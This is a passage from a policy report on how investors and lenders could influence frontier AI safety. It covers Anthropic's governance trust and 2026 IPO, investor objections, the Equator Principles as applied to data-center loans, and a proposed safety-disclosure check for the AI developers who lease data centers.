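It is uncertain how independent the trust will be. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and considers it better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

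Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and throughout the case. That voting power excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. CBS News counted $81.3 billion of shares in the IPO, before the underwriters' extra shares, which is about 5.4% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. The buyers' share of the relevant votes would be somewhat larger because Class N shares carry no votes, but even all the buyers together might not reach 10%.

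Shareholders can more easily bring a claim under Delaware law. Holders of at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance the interests they must consider. A court would usually side with directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could defend. A lawsuit might succeed if the board ignored safety altogether, but probably not if it considered a risk and accepted it.

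Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, studies how the model could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. Sharma explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create.

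In most cases, management makes the final decision on whether to release a model. The trust could replace four directors, and the board could presumably dismiss the chief executive, but either would be a slow way to stop a release. Frazier had not seen an explicit requirement that managers defer to the board. At OpenAI, too, the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though the company's Safety and Security Committee can intervene.

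Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo. If a delay cost it a fifth of a quarter's revenue, the loss would be $3.4 billion, or less than 3% of the cash it held before the IPO, so it could afford one such delay. Repeated delays would be harder to afford, because Anthropic had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing capacity, and some of those contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. The more immediate pressure to release probably comes from competitors and the share price.

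### The objections

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets and more than 750,000 members. In mid-October, he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pause the company's IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Arguing partly as an investor, he warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could severely damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026).

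Anthropic contacted Levine within days, and on October 15 it announced that METR would get employee-level access to assess the risks of its models. Levine's letter could have influenced little more than the date of the announcement, because Amodei had already proposed in September that outside evaluators be placed inside leading developers, and Altman and Elon Musk had supported the idea.

Levine was not satisfied, and on November 2 he repeated his warnings and added that the offering would weaken shareholders' rights, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported. He had little financial leverage. 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* put the city's existing exposure to Anthropic below $10 million, or about 0.003% of the pension funds' assets.

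SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay its IPO, as Investing.com reported in *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. Then, on October 21, it published a letter urging Goldman Sachs to postpone the offering, and it sent similar requests to two other underwriters, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley.

Underwriters were a sensible target because they can refuse to proceed until they are satisfied with the company's answers, and a warning letter makes it harder for a bank to argue later that it had no reason to look into a problem. But underwriters earn their fees only if the sale goes ahead. On November 10, SOC Investment Group urged prospective buyers of the shares to be cautious about the offering. That month, critics organized through the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, also published a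 statement.

Other objections were financial. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, pointed to the company's enormous spending commitments and its unaudited 2026 results. These arguments fit securities law better than a claim that AI is dangerous does, because they concern whether investors can trust the figures in the prospectus.

Anthropic publicly answered safety concerns by saying it could manage the risks and still run a business. In a video for prospective investors, Amodei said the company had to handle the technology's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and remaining viable, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, called a stock market debut "ill-advised" in September, according to Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm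 bells for civilization* (2026).

### Whether the objections changed the terms

Anthropic did not postpone the sale, and on November 18 it set the price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), compared with $965 billion in its last private round in May. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that demand was strong and that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

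The shares opened the next day at $111.50, up 34% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, up 17%, on a day when US share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers had paid $81.3 billion for shares that were worth about $14 billion more at the closing price. Anthropic could probably have charged more, so the objections had not left it short of buyers.

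They may still have lowered the price a little. Before the sale, some reports had mentioned a valuation of $2 trillion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public benefit status. But a falling stock market and a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a second-quarter profit of $974 million, are more obvious reasons for a valuation below $2 trillion.

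The objectors also represented too little demand to have much effect. If Levine's pension funds had planned to put 0.5% of their assets into the IPO and then refused to take part, Anthropic would have had to find other buyers for $1.65 billion of shares, about 2% of the offering. Pension funds that track an index also cannot stay out for long, because they have to buy the shares once the index includes them.

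The governance terms did not improve for outside shareholders either. The first page of the amendment filed on November 2, after the letters from Levine and SOC, has the same 50.1% vote for the founders, role for the trust and non-voting shares as the original filing a week earlier. There is no public evidence that Anthropic gave buyers a new right or a new promise about safety in response to an objection.

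Anthropic added text on AI safety to its disclosures, and critics may have had some influence on the wording. SEC staff may have had more, since they routinely comment on a draft prospectus and ask for changes. They usually publish those comments and the company's replies at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so from mid-December 2026 investors may be able to see whether the SEC asked for the new text.

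## How the Equator Principles apply to data-center loans

The Equator Principles are a voluntary framework for banks that lend to large construction projects. Before lending, a bank examines the project's environmental and social risks, including harm to third parties, and it refuses the loan if the project does not meet the requirements. When Anthropic sold shares, by contrast, its underwriters had to check whether the prospectus was true, but nobody had to check whether the company's models might harm third parties.

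Ten financial institutions launched the Principles in 2003, according to the Equator Principles website, and signatories have revised them three times since. The current text, Equator Principles (2020), covers every country and industry. The Principles had 126 signatories in June 2026, according to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), compared with 138 at the end of 2022, according to the Equator Principles Association's *Activity Report 2022*.

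BankTrack, which campaigns on what banks finance, notes that many banks, particularly in the United States, left the Equator Principles in 2024. JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were among them, and *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) lists all four among the biggest backers of data centers. Nordea left in April 2026, although it told Net Zero Investor that it still applies environmental and social criteria to project finance (*Nordea exits environmental project finance network*).

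A data-center developer can borrow from very large banks that have not signed the Equator Principles. But most big loans need many lenders, and a single signatory can make the whole project follow the Principles' procedure, because it is not allowed to lend even its own share unless the project complies.

Signing the Equator Principles creates no legal rights for anyone outside the bank. Each signatory must also make its own decision on each loan. To comply with competition law, the signatories rule out any "collective boycott" of a client, sector or project, so they could not agree to stop financing data centers for a developer with poor safety practices.

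### Which loans the Principles cover

| Financial product | When the Principles apply |
|---|---|
| Project finance, or advice on it | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Corporate loan for a project | Most of the loan is for a project that the borrower effectively controls; the whole loan and the bank's own share are each at least $50 million; the loan runs for at least two years |
| Bridge loan of less than two years | The borrower intends to replace it with project finance or a corporate loan that would qualify |
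| Loan to refinance or buy a project | The original loan followed the Principles, the project has not changed materially, and construction is unfinished |

Large data centers easily exceed these amounts, so how the borrower will use the money matters more. *The Equator Principles Implementation Note* (Equator Principles Association, 2020) gives the example of a $500 million corporate loan, of which $300 million pays for a new wind farm. The loan qualifies because more than half of it is for a new project. A three-year loan of the same amount to fund another company's general operations does not qualify.

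The debt behind AI consists largely of corporate bonds for general use, which the Principles do not cover. The Principles also do not require new lenders to keep the original environmental and social conditions when the owner of a finished data center replaces its construction loan with new debt.

A bank may use the same framework for other loans, but the association asked banks not to call this "applying the Equator Principles", since such a loan would not meet all the requirements.

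### A loan from application to repayment

Suppose a project company asks a signatory to join a $2 billion loan for a new data center.

1. The bank puts the project in a category. Category A projects could cause significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B projects could cause limited harm, mostly at the site, that is largely reversible and that well-known measures can address. Category C projects cause little or none. Many of the later requirements apply to every Category A project but only to the riskier ones in Category B.
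2. The borrower assesses the risks to workers, local communities and the environment, including human rights and climate risks. Category A requires a full environmental and social impact assessment. If the project will emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, the borrower must also compare it with lower-emission alternatives.
3. The bank checks the project against a standard. In 35 "designated" countries, which are rich members of the OECD and include the United States, the standard is national law. Elsewhere it is a set of standards from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies.
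4. The borrower writes a plan to manage the risks, consults local people, and sets up a way for them and for workers to complain. If the project falls short of the standard, the bank and borrower agree on an action plan to close the gaps.
5. For Category A and the riskier Category B projects, an independent consultant reviews the borrower's work and advises the bank on whether the project complies.
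6. In the loan contract, the borrower promises to obey environmental and social laws, follow its plans, and report at least once a year. If it breaks a promise, the bank first works with it on a remedy. If the breach continues after a grace period, the bank may declare a default.
7. Outside experts monitor the riskier projects for the life of the loan, and the bank publishes yearly totals of the deals it has financed under the Principles. It also submits project names for publication if clients consent.

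The emissions threshold is low relative to what data centers emit. A data center that draws 29 megawatts around the clock from a grid emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour causes about 102,000 tonnes of emissions a year (0.4 × 29 × 8,760). The largest new campuses need more than thirty times as much power.

Staff at NatWest, a British bank, begin with a structured questionnaire, according to NatWest Group's *Equator Principles*. A specialist team then assesses compliance and records its findings in the credit application, and riskier loans may go to a risk committee. The bank applied the Principles to 45 project finance deals in 2025, 20 of them in the United States, up from 28 deals, 12 of them in the United States, in 2024. The specialists' opinion reaches the people who approve the loan before they decide, so a question about AI safety practices would need to be part of the same credit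 application to inform their decision.

### What the 2026 guidance adds for data centers

In May 2026, Equator Principles (2026) published *Guidance to Support Effective Application of the Equator Principles for Data Centre Projects*, written by the engineering firm Arup. The guidance creates no new requirements. It is public, but the Equator Principles office gave signatories extra technical material.

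Arup pays a lot of attention to associated facilities, which are facilities that the loan does not fund, that would not have been built or expanded without the project, and that the project needs to be viable. For a data center, these may include power plants, substations, transmission lines, water pipes, sewage works and fiber-optic routes. Arup warns that they can do more harm than the data center itself. Gas power plants are an increasingly common example, because developers can build data centers faster than utilities can connect them to the grid.

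The bank has to consider a power plant that exists only because of the loan, even if another company owns it, so the Principles extend beyond the borrower's own property. They probably don't extend to a frontier model trained in the data center, although one could argue that the model also exists only because of the loan. The Principles cover associated facilities, and a model is not a facility. A developer refused one building could also probably train the model in another.

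Arup advises banks to assume that a data center's risks may be significant until the client shows otherwise. The table gives Arup's main criteria and example for each category.

| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Undeveloped land, sensitive surroundings, or people who may have to move | Established industrial or commercial area, away from the most sensitive places | Existing building |
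| Power and water | Extensive new facilities, new fossil-fuel plant, carbon-intensive grid, or heavy water use in a dry region | Mostly existing supplies | Existing supplies and a fairly clean grid |
| Example | New campus of about 1,000 megawatts | 80-megawatt shared data center on a former warehouse site | 5-megawatt data center in a converted depot |

None of these criteria depends on what the computers do. A campus that trains frontier models and one that streams films would be in the same category if their sites and power supplies were alike. A developer could store the weights of a dangerous model in a small Category C data center, where the bank would worry mainly about noise, refrigerant leaks and electronic waste.

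Arup's questions about control come closest to the problem of AI tenants. The borrower is often a landlord, and the tenant decides how much computing to do and therefore how much electricity and water the building uses. Arup says banks should ask which activities the borrower does not control, how much they matter, and whether the borrower can get others to meet international standards. Banks should also ask whether tenant contracts contain environmental and social obligations, with penalties, independent monitoring and a way to escalate problems. A bank could ask a borrower all of these questions about AI safety with only small changes in wording.

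A bank would have to ask early. Arup divides a project into stages and shows the bank's influence falling from one to the next. While the developer is still choosing a site and drafting contracts, a bank can affect the design, the standards and who answers to whom. During construction, it can mostly refine management and reporting. Once the data center is running, it can do little more than monitor and suggest small improvements.

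This timing is especially awkward for AI safety because a tenant may train several generations of models during a long loan, and nobody can test them before the contracts are signed. By the time the bank had test results, it would have lost almost all the influence it had before signing. Any right to act on those results would have to be in the contracts from the start.

### A worked example

The Category A example in the Equator Principles guidance is a hypothetical campus of ten buildings on at least 300,000 square meters of undeveloped land. The site is in a dry region near small communities, and its cooling system needs a lot of water. The borrower is constructing the buildings and will lease them to a technology company.

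Another company will build a renewable power farm, and the campus will buy more than 60% of its expected output. The farm will not be ready until the campus's third year of operation, so a local utility will supply gas-fired power until then. The project also needs a new substation and about 10 kilometers of power line. When the bank receives the application, construction has already begun and nobody has consulted the neighbors.

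The country is on the designated list, and its law does not require a full impact assessment, so a bank that relied on national law alone might have little to review. Under Arup's approach, the bank decides that this law does not cover the project's particular risks, and it also applies three IFC standards, which cover risk management, resources and pollution, and community health and safety. It tells the borrower to carry out a full assessment and to provide a water strategy, proper consultation, a working complaints process, and a plan for coordinating with the owners of the power plant, farm and substation.

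The borrower will not control the computers, so the bank also checks the lease for performance targets, audit rights and reporting duties that will continue after the tenant moves in. A bank could use audit rights to get evidence about AI safety practices, but in this example they cover only environmental and social performance in Arup's sense, such as water use.

The example also shows how a large harm can go uncounted. Computers drawing 1,000 megawatts at full load use 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. If gas plants supplied all of it at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, emissions would be about 3.5 million tonnes, or 35 times the threshold. But the Principles count only the borrower's direct emissions and those from energy it buys. Arup points out that when a tenant controls the electricity use, the emissions may be counted as the tenant's rather than the borrower's. Arup encourages banks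 to consider these emissions anyway, though the Principles do not require it.

Even for carbon, which the Principles cover in detail, the division between landlord and tenant can leave most of a data center's emissions out of the landlord's accounts. Those accounts are much less likely to reflect how a tenant's AI model behaves than how much electricity the tenant uses.

### What the guidance leaves out about use

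Section 3.8.5, "Use of Data", is the only part of the guidance about what a data center is used for. It is four sentences long and comes last in a list of additional impacts. It covers risks to privacy and freedom of expression, for example where a government can intercept communications, restrict content, shut down networks or demand access to data stored in the country.

Arup says that "data centre operators typically do not control the downstream use of digital services". This is generally true, since an operator that leases space to a tenant cannot read the tenant's encrypted files.

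Banks should consider risks from data use in proportion to the circumstances, including local regulation, governance, who the borrower's clients are and what those clients intend to do. A careful bank could treat this as a reason to ask whether the tenant trains frontier models.

But the section ends by leaving each bank to judge data use and the data center's purpose case by case, under its own list of exclusions or sensitive industries. Such a list might rule out lending for certain weapons, or require a senior committee to review a loan for gambling. This works well when the industry itself is the problem, but badly for AI safety, because the bank needs to distinguish between tenants in the same industry that may protect their models very differently.

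Arup treats a landlord's lack of control over a tenant's electricity use as a reason for the bank to examine the lease and ask who is accountable. But after noting the same lack of control over data use, it recommends that the bank rely on its own lists. Arup may have thought, reasonably, that environmental consultants could not judge a data center's purpose, but it could have advised banks to hire someone who can.

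The guidance does not cover model safety. It includes nothing about dangerous capabilities, model weights, safety frameworks or halting a release. Its 41 pages mention AI only as a type of workload, customer or building that needs a lot of power and cooling. "Safety" always concerns workers, neighbors or fire, and "model" always means a type of contract or business arrangement.

One possible reason is that impact assessors do not see AI as a new kind of problem. *The Main Thing Is to Keep the Main Thing*, from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), reports that interest in AI data centers was very high at the signatories' 2025 meeting. It raises the question of whether such projects pose any unique challenges for assessors beyond their scale.

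### Whether the Principles change projects

The most direct evidence, published by BankTrack, is unfavorable. In 2020 BankTrack looked for signs of consultation and complaints processes at 37 projects that banks had financed under the Principles, in high-risk sectors such as oil, gas, mining and hydropower. It found no sign of one or both at 24 projects (65%), including 16 (43% of all 37) where it found neither.

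It then studied nine projects more closely. People living near them said consultation was unsatisfactory and that they had no effective way to obtain a remedy. BankTrack has also published analyses of four fossil-fuel projects, including the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, that it believes broke the Principles' minimum standards.

These studies are better at showing failures than at measuring the effect of the Principles. BankTrack chose sectors where trouble was likely, and a complaints process may exist without leaving any public evidence. BankTrack also had no comparison group. If 90% of similar projects without Equator loans had lacked such evidence, the 65% would look like an improvement.

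Outsiders can't easily do better, because banks publish little about individual projects. BankTrack calls the reporting of project names "patchy", since clients can withhold consent. For example, the Singaporean bank DBS left four names out of its report for 2025, according to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* database. The office that publishes these reports does not verify them or check how banks apply the Principles.

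The Equator Principles Association, the signatories' body, answered many of its critics in *EPA Response to Feedback During Review of the EPs* (2019). ERM, a consultancy, had recommended validating banks' reports and imposing sanctions for serious failures. The association replied that it was not considering external validation. It left open the possibility of a joint complaints process, but BankTrack says a later chair ruled this out.

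ERM also suggested in 2018 that each bank audit its own use of the Principles every five years. The association declined to add this to the 2020 text, but full signatories must now have a sample of their deals independently reviewed at least every three years and publish a summary.

Public campaigns have also had some effect on the rules. After signatories financed the Dakota Access Pipeline in the United States, BankTrack and Indigenous groups campaigned for a major overhaul. The 2020 version required banks to compare consultation with Indigenous peoples against the IFC standard even in designated countries, which the association called a substantial move forward. BankTrack had also wanted an end to new fossil-fuel loans, but the 2020 version did not include one.

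Two of the association's 2019 replies bear on AI. Shift, a nonprofit that advises on business and human rights, wanted banks to use their influence to address the worst harms to people, including harms that third parties cause. The association did not adopt this, citing its view that the Principles were a framework for managing risk rather than for setting policy. Shift also proposed counting the end users of whatever a project produces as affected people. The new text covered workers on the project itself, but the association's reply did not mention end users. A proposal to cover the victims of a misused AI model would go further than either of Shift's proposals.

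### How the guide by Environmental Defense Fund and Nuveen compares

The Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group, and Nuveen, an asset manager, published the investor guide *Decoding Data Centers* (Howell, Mandel and colleagues, 2026) two months before Arup's guide. It lists more than 75 questions about energy, water, local impacts and governance.

Arup mostly advises a bank on what to ask the borrower, while Howell and colleagues write separate questions for technology companies, utilities, chipmakers and property developers, including companies that a project lender might never meet. A shareholder or bond buyer can put these questions directly to Microsoft or Google, which are often the data centers' tenants. Howell and colleagues also expect large listed tenants to pass their own environmental standards on to the private developers who build for them.

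They do not ask about safety practices either. Their only question about AI models is how the models' efficiency affects demand for energy and water. But an investor could easily adapt their governance questions to cover dangerous capabilities. Those questions cover who on the board and among the executives is accountable for energy, water and community risks, what expertise the directors have, and whether executive pay depends on managing the risks well.

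Howell and colleagues justify their questions mainly by the money investors could lose. They cite Data Center Watch, which found that 20 projects worth an estimated $98 billion were delayed or halted in the second quarter of 2025, many because of local opposition. According to Crosman, opposition has not slowed the large US banks but has made them rethink how they manage risk. Banks may also face lawsuits. Thyagarajan (2026), in *Can banks financing AI data centres be held liable*, reports on a study suggesting that people in India could bring claims against banks that fail to assess local environmental harm.

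Neighbors can hurt the lender by delaying construction, so the lender has a financial reason to care about noise and water use. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model may live on another continent and not know which data center the developer used, and they have no comparable way to hurt the lender.

### What would have to be added

To cover AI safety conduct, signatories would have to change almost every step of the procedure.

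| Step | Now | Addition for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to protect | Workers and local communities | Anyone whom the tenant's models could seriously harm |
| Category | Site, scale, power and water | Whether the tenant will train or run frontier models, or store their weights |
| Assessment | The building and associated facilities | The tenant's capability tests, safeguards, security, incidents and rules for halting a release |
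| Standard | National law or IFC standards | A minimum standard for frontier developers |
| Independent review | Environmental and social consultant | An AI evaluator with access to the tenant's models and records |
| Monitoring | Reports at least once a year | Further reports when the tenant releases a major model, has a serious incident or weakens its safety framework |

The existing categories would need little rewriting, since "irreversible or unprecedented" harm fairly describes what many people fear from frontier AI. The signatories would mainly have to decide to count the risks of a tenant's models among the project's risks.

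The lack of a common standard for AI safety is a harder problem. A consultant can compare water pollution with a published limit, but AI developers write their own safety frameworks and, as METR found, do not agree on how much risk is acceptable. Signatories could start by requiring that a tenant have a framework, follow it, and let an outsider confirm that it does. This would identify tenants that violate their frameworks, but not tenants whose frameworks are too weak.

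The bank would also have to get information and promises from the tenant through the lease, as it already tries to do for water and energy. It would have to arrange this before the tenant signs.

Such changes could begin in a few places. The IFC is revising the standards on which the Principles rest, its staff told the signatories' 2025 meeting (Equator Principles, 2025). In 2023 the signatories also announced a review of the Principles themselves, though BankTrack has seen no timetable for it. The UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative's *Data Centres and AI Services Sector Brief* (UNEP FI, 2026) is meant to help banks screen transactions and talk to clients. It covers AI services as well as buildings, so a future edition would be a natural place for questions about safety.

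An individual bank can already act under Principle 3, which lets a signatory, at its sole discretion, also check a project against other standards relevant to its specific risks and impose extra requirements. A bank could use that power on its next data-center loan to ask who the tenant is, whether the tenant trains frontier models, and which outside party has checked that the tenant follows its safety framework.

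## Checking the AI tenant behind a data-center loan

Banks learn a lot about a data center's tenant before they lend, because the tenant's rent repays the loan. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that works on these deals, treats a data-center bond's rating as essentially a rating of the lease. Lenders mostly want to know whether the tenant will pay for the next 15 or 20 years. Since late 2025 some banks in Asia have also asked who will use the computers, and a check on AI safety practices could build on those questions.

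### What lenders examine

Clifford Chance finds that every rating agency gives the tenant's ability to pay more weight than any other single factor, and that a well-drafted lease cannot make up for a weak tenant. Hyperscalers are the easiest tenants to lend against, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack that rent out computing power for AI, often have weaker credit, so lenders may want a hyperscaler to guarantee their rent.

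Two bond sales suggest roughly how much a stronger tenant lowers borrowing costs. The same sponsor used the same basic structure for River Bend in Louisiana and Beacon Point in Texas, about six weeks apart. At River Bend a hyperscaler guaranteed an unrated tenant, while at Beacon Point the tenant was a hyperscaler. Investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower at Beacon Point, which saves about $2 million a year per $1 billion borrowed. Clifford Chance cautions that timing and protections against construction risk also differed.

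Lenders then look at how long the lease lasts and how the tenant could leave. Rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant can decline, so the first term should be long enough to repay most or all of the debt. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that several tenants ended or withdrew from major leases in 2025, leaving developers with empty buildings and lenders with more risk. Fees for leaving early may not cover the debt. The rating agency KBRA found that they did not fully cover the debt tied to the leases in one set of loans to QTS, a data-center company.

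Having only one large tenant is also a risk. Moody's *Case Study* of WULF Compute, another data-center company, examined how much of the company's income depended on a few tenants and counted Google's support for the largest, Fluidstack, as a stabilizing factor.

The table compares three campuses, using announcements by KBRA (2026), Hut 8 (2025) and Meta (2025). At two of them, the tenant and the AI developer that will use the computers are different companies. Oracle aims to use the Michigan campus for OpenAI, according to The Star's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026), and Fluidstack leased River Bend on behalf of Anthropic, according to New Project Media's *JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs to back Hut 8’s Louisiana data center*.

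| | Michigan campus | River Bend | Hyperion, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Related Digital and Blackstone | Hut 8 | Blue Owl funds (80%) and Meta (20%) |
| Tenant | A unit of Oracle | Fluidstack | Meta |
| AI developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
| Lease | Long enough to repay notes due in 2045 | 15 years, with three five-year renewal options | Four years, with options to extend |
| Guarantee | Oracle guarantees the leases | Google guarantees the rent and related costs | Meta may owe a capped payment if it leaves in the first 16 years |

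The Michigan project company sold $14 billion of notes with a 7.5% coupon, so it owes about $1.05 billion a year in interest alone. KBRA assumes in its rating that income will average 1.14 times the debt payments. A fall in income of about 12% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.14) would use up that margin, so lenders dislike any clause that lets a tenant withhold rent. Oracle's unit must start paying rent on a fixed date and cannot cancel the lease if the buildings are late. The lease is triple-net, which means the unit also pays all the operating costs.

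Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion look far too short to support the debt. Bondholders rely instead on a residual value guarantee, under which Meta may have to pay an amount based on what the campus is worth when Meta leaves. The Information reported that S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, partly because of this guarantee.

KBRA's announcement about the Michigan notes covers construction, operating costs and lease terms but does not mention OpenAI, the AI developer that would use the campus.

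### The contracts between a lender and an AI developer

At River Bend, two companies stand between the lenders and Anthropic:

- Lenders → construction debt → Hut 8's project company
- Hut 8's project company → building → Fluidstack
- Fluidstack → computing capacity → Anthropic
- Google → guarantee of Fluidstack's rent → Hut 8's project company

The lease is worth $7 billion over 15 years, with rent rising 3% a year. Fluidstack would therefore owe about $376 million in the first year and $569 million in the last. Google's guarantee covers this rent and about $2 billion of costs such as energy and insurance.

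If Anthropic lost customers after a safety scandal and Fluidstack could no longer pay the rent, Google would have to pay it. Google therefore has a much stronger financial reason than the lenders to check Anthropic's safety practices. But Google competes with Anthropic, which might not want to show a rival its test results or security plans.

Lawyers use the term flow-down for passing a duty in the loan contract on to Anthropic through Hut 8's and Fluidstack's own contracts.

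A lender could ask the tenant to promise safety information directly in a common document that both sign, the subordination, non-disturbance and attornment agreement (SNDA). In an SNDA, the lender promises to leave the tenant in place if it takes over the building, and the tenant promises to keep paying rent. Clifford Chance counts an SNDA on lenders' standard terms among the essentials of a financeable lease. At Hyperion, the promise of safety information would bind Meta, which develops its own models, but at River Bend it would bind only Fluidstack, which would still have to get the information from Anthropic.

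### Banks that ask who uses the computers

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, but in January 2026 those companies could still legally rent the chips in data centers outside China. Even so, at least nine bankers at global lenders had privately expressed concern about financing such access, according to *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips*, a Bloomberg report in The Star.

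PaleBlueDot AI wanted to borrow about $300 million for chips in Tokyo that Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, would use. The loan had made little progress despite months of work by JPMorgan bankers. A Western bank had already declined to finance a Malaysian data-center operator in late 2025 because of a link to China. No law prohibited either deal, but the bankers worried about how Washington would react. These deals are the closest precedents for a bank refusing a lawful data-center loan because of who would use the computers.

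Banks can still overlook the risks posed by a data center's customer. In 2025 JPMorgan and Citigroup each committed about $120 million to a $2.8 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres for a facility in Malaysia. The data center had service contracts with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that the US government was investigating over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws, and Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no evidence of diversion. The Information later covered the loan in *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. By mid-November 2026 the two banks had reportedly added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*).

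That same week, the US Commerce Department announced a stricter rule, which took effect on November 19. It is meant to stop users from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power remotely, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Companies now need a license to export certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Data centers anywhere that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China may also need a license.

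Within days, four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although nobody had reported a cancellation (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, 2026). The largest was a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge. Lenders began inspecting lists of end customers and requiring a US license before releasing money (The News International, *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres*, 2026). A private credit fund also backed away from lending $300 million for chips in Thailand that Tencent was expected to use.

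Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but had not drawn any of it by early December, as lenders including Citigroup and ING asked whether the chips could legally be shipped to and used in Indonesia. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) also quotes Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, who expects data-center operators to ask customers to identify who will use the computing capacity and to require them to report changes in ownership or use. A lender concerned about AI safety would need the same information.

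Lenders have a strong reason to ask about licenses, since a borrower without one may end up with no chips and no rent. They have less reason to check a developer's safety practices, because a developer with poor practices can usually keep paying rent.

Banks also use an older form of screening, the sanctions check, in which they compare the names of customers and their owners with official lists of people and companies they may not deal with. A frontier AI developer that protects its models poorly still passes this check unless a government has listed it.

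The Equator Principles guidance leaves questions about a data center's purpose to each bank's lists of excluded and sensitive industries. A bank could add an entry requiring senior approval for any loan to a data center whose main user trains frontier models and has no published safety framework. A loan officer could apply that rule in minutes, without judging a framework's quality.

### A possible safety check for AI tenants

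A lender that wanted to go further could ask for the same few documents on every large data-center loan.

| Request | Who supplies it | When | Where to write the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of companies that will train frontier models or store their weights at the site | Tenant | Before signing the lease, and before any change | Lease clauses on use, subleasing and assignment |
| Safety framework | AI developer | Before signing the lease, and after each revision | Developer's contract for computing capacity, with a matching clause in the lease |
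| Outside evaluation of whether the developer follows its framework | Evaluator acceptable to the lenders | Before the first loan payment, then yearly | Loan conditions and the capacity contract |
| Serious safety incidents | AI developer | Two years' history before the first loan payment, then prompt notice of new ones | Reporting clauses in the capacity contract and lease |
| Statement on the security of model weights | Each company that controls part of the site's security | Before the computers start work, then yearly | Operating agreement |

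The security statement is the only item specific to the building. At the Michigan campus, Oracle's unit is responsible for all operations, so it would probably have to report on guards and locks as well as networks. OpenAI would report on which of its own staff could access the model weights. If a building's owner provides the guards, the lender could get part of the statement from the owner, which is its borrower.

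A developer's security plans and the results of its tests for biological weapons risks should not go to dozens of lenders. The lenders could instead appoint one adviser to read these documents and tell them only which requirements the developer had failed to meet. Arup already had a similar role at Hyperion, as technical and environmental independent engineer.

Timing would be harder, because the duties have to be in the lease before the tenant signs it, and lenders often commit after that. When Hut 8 announced its signed lease at River Bend, it had agreed on only high-level loan terms with JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. Lenders would therefore need to publish a standard safety clause that landlords' lawyers could put in the first draft of a lease. Drafting leases with financing in mind would not be new, since Clifford Chance already advises landlords to draft them with a target credit rating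 in mind.

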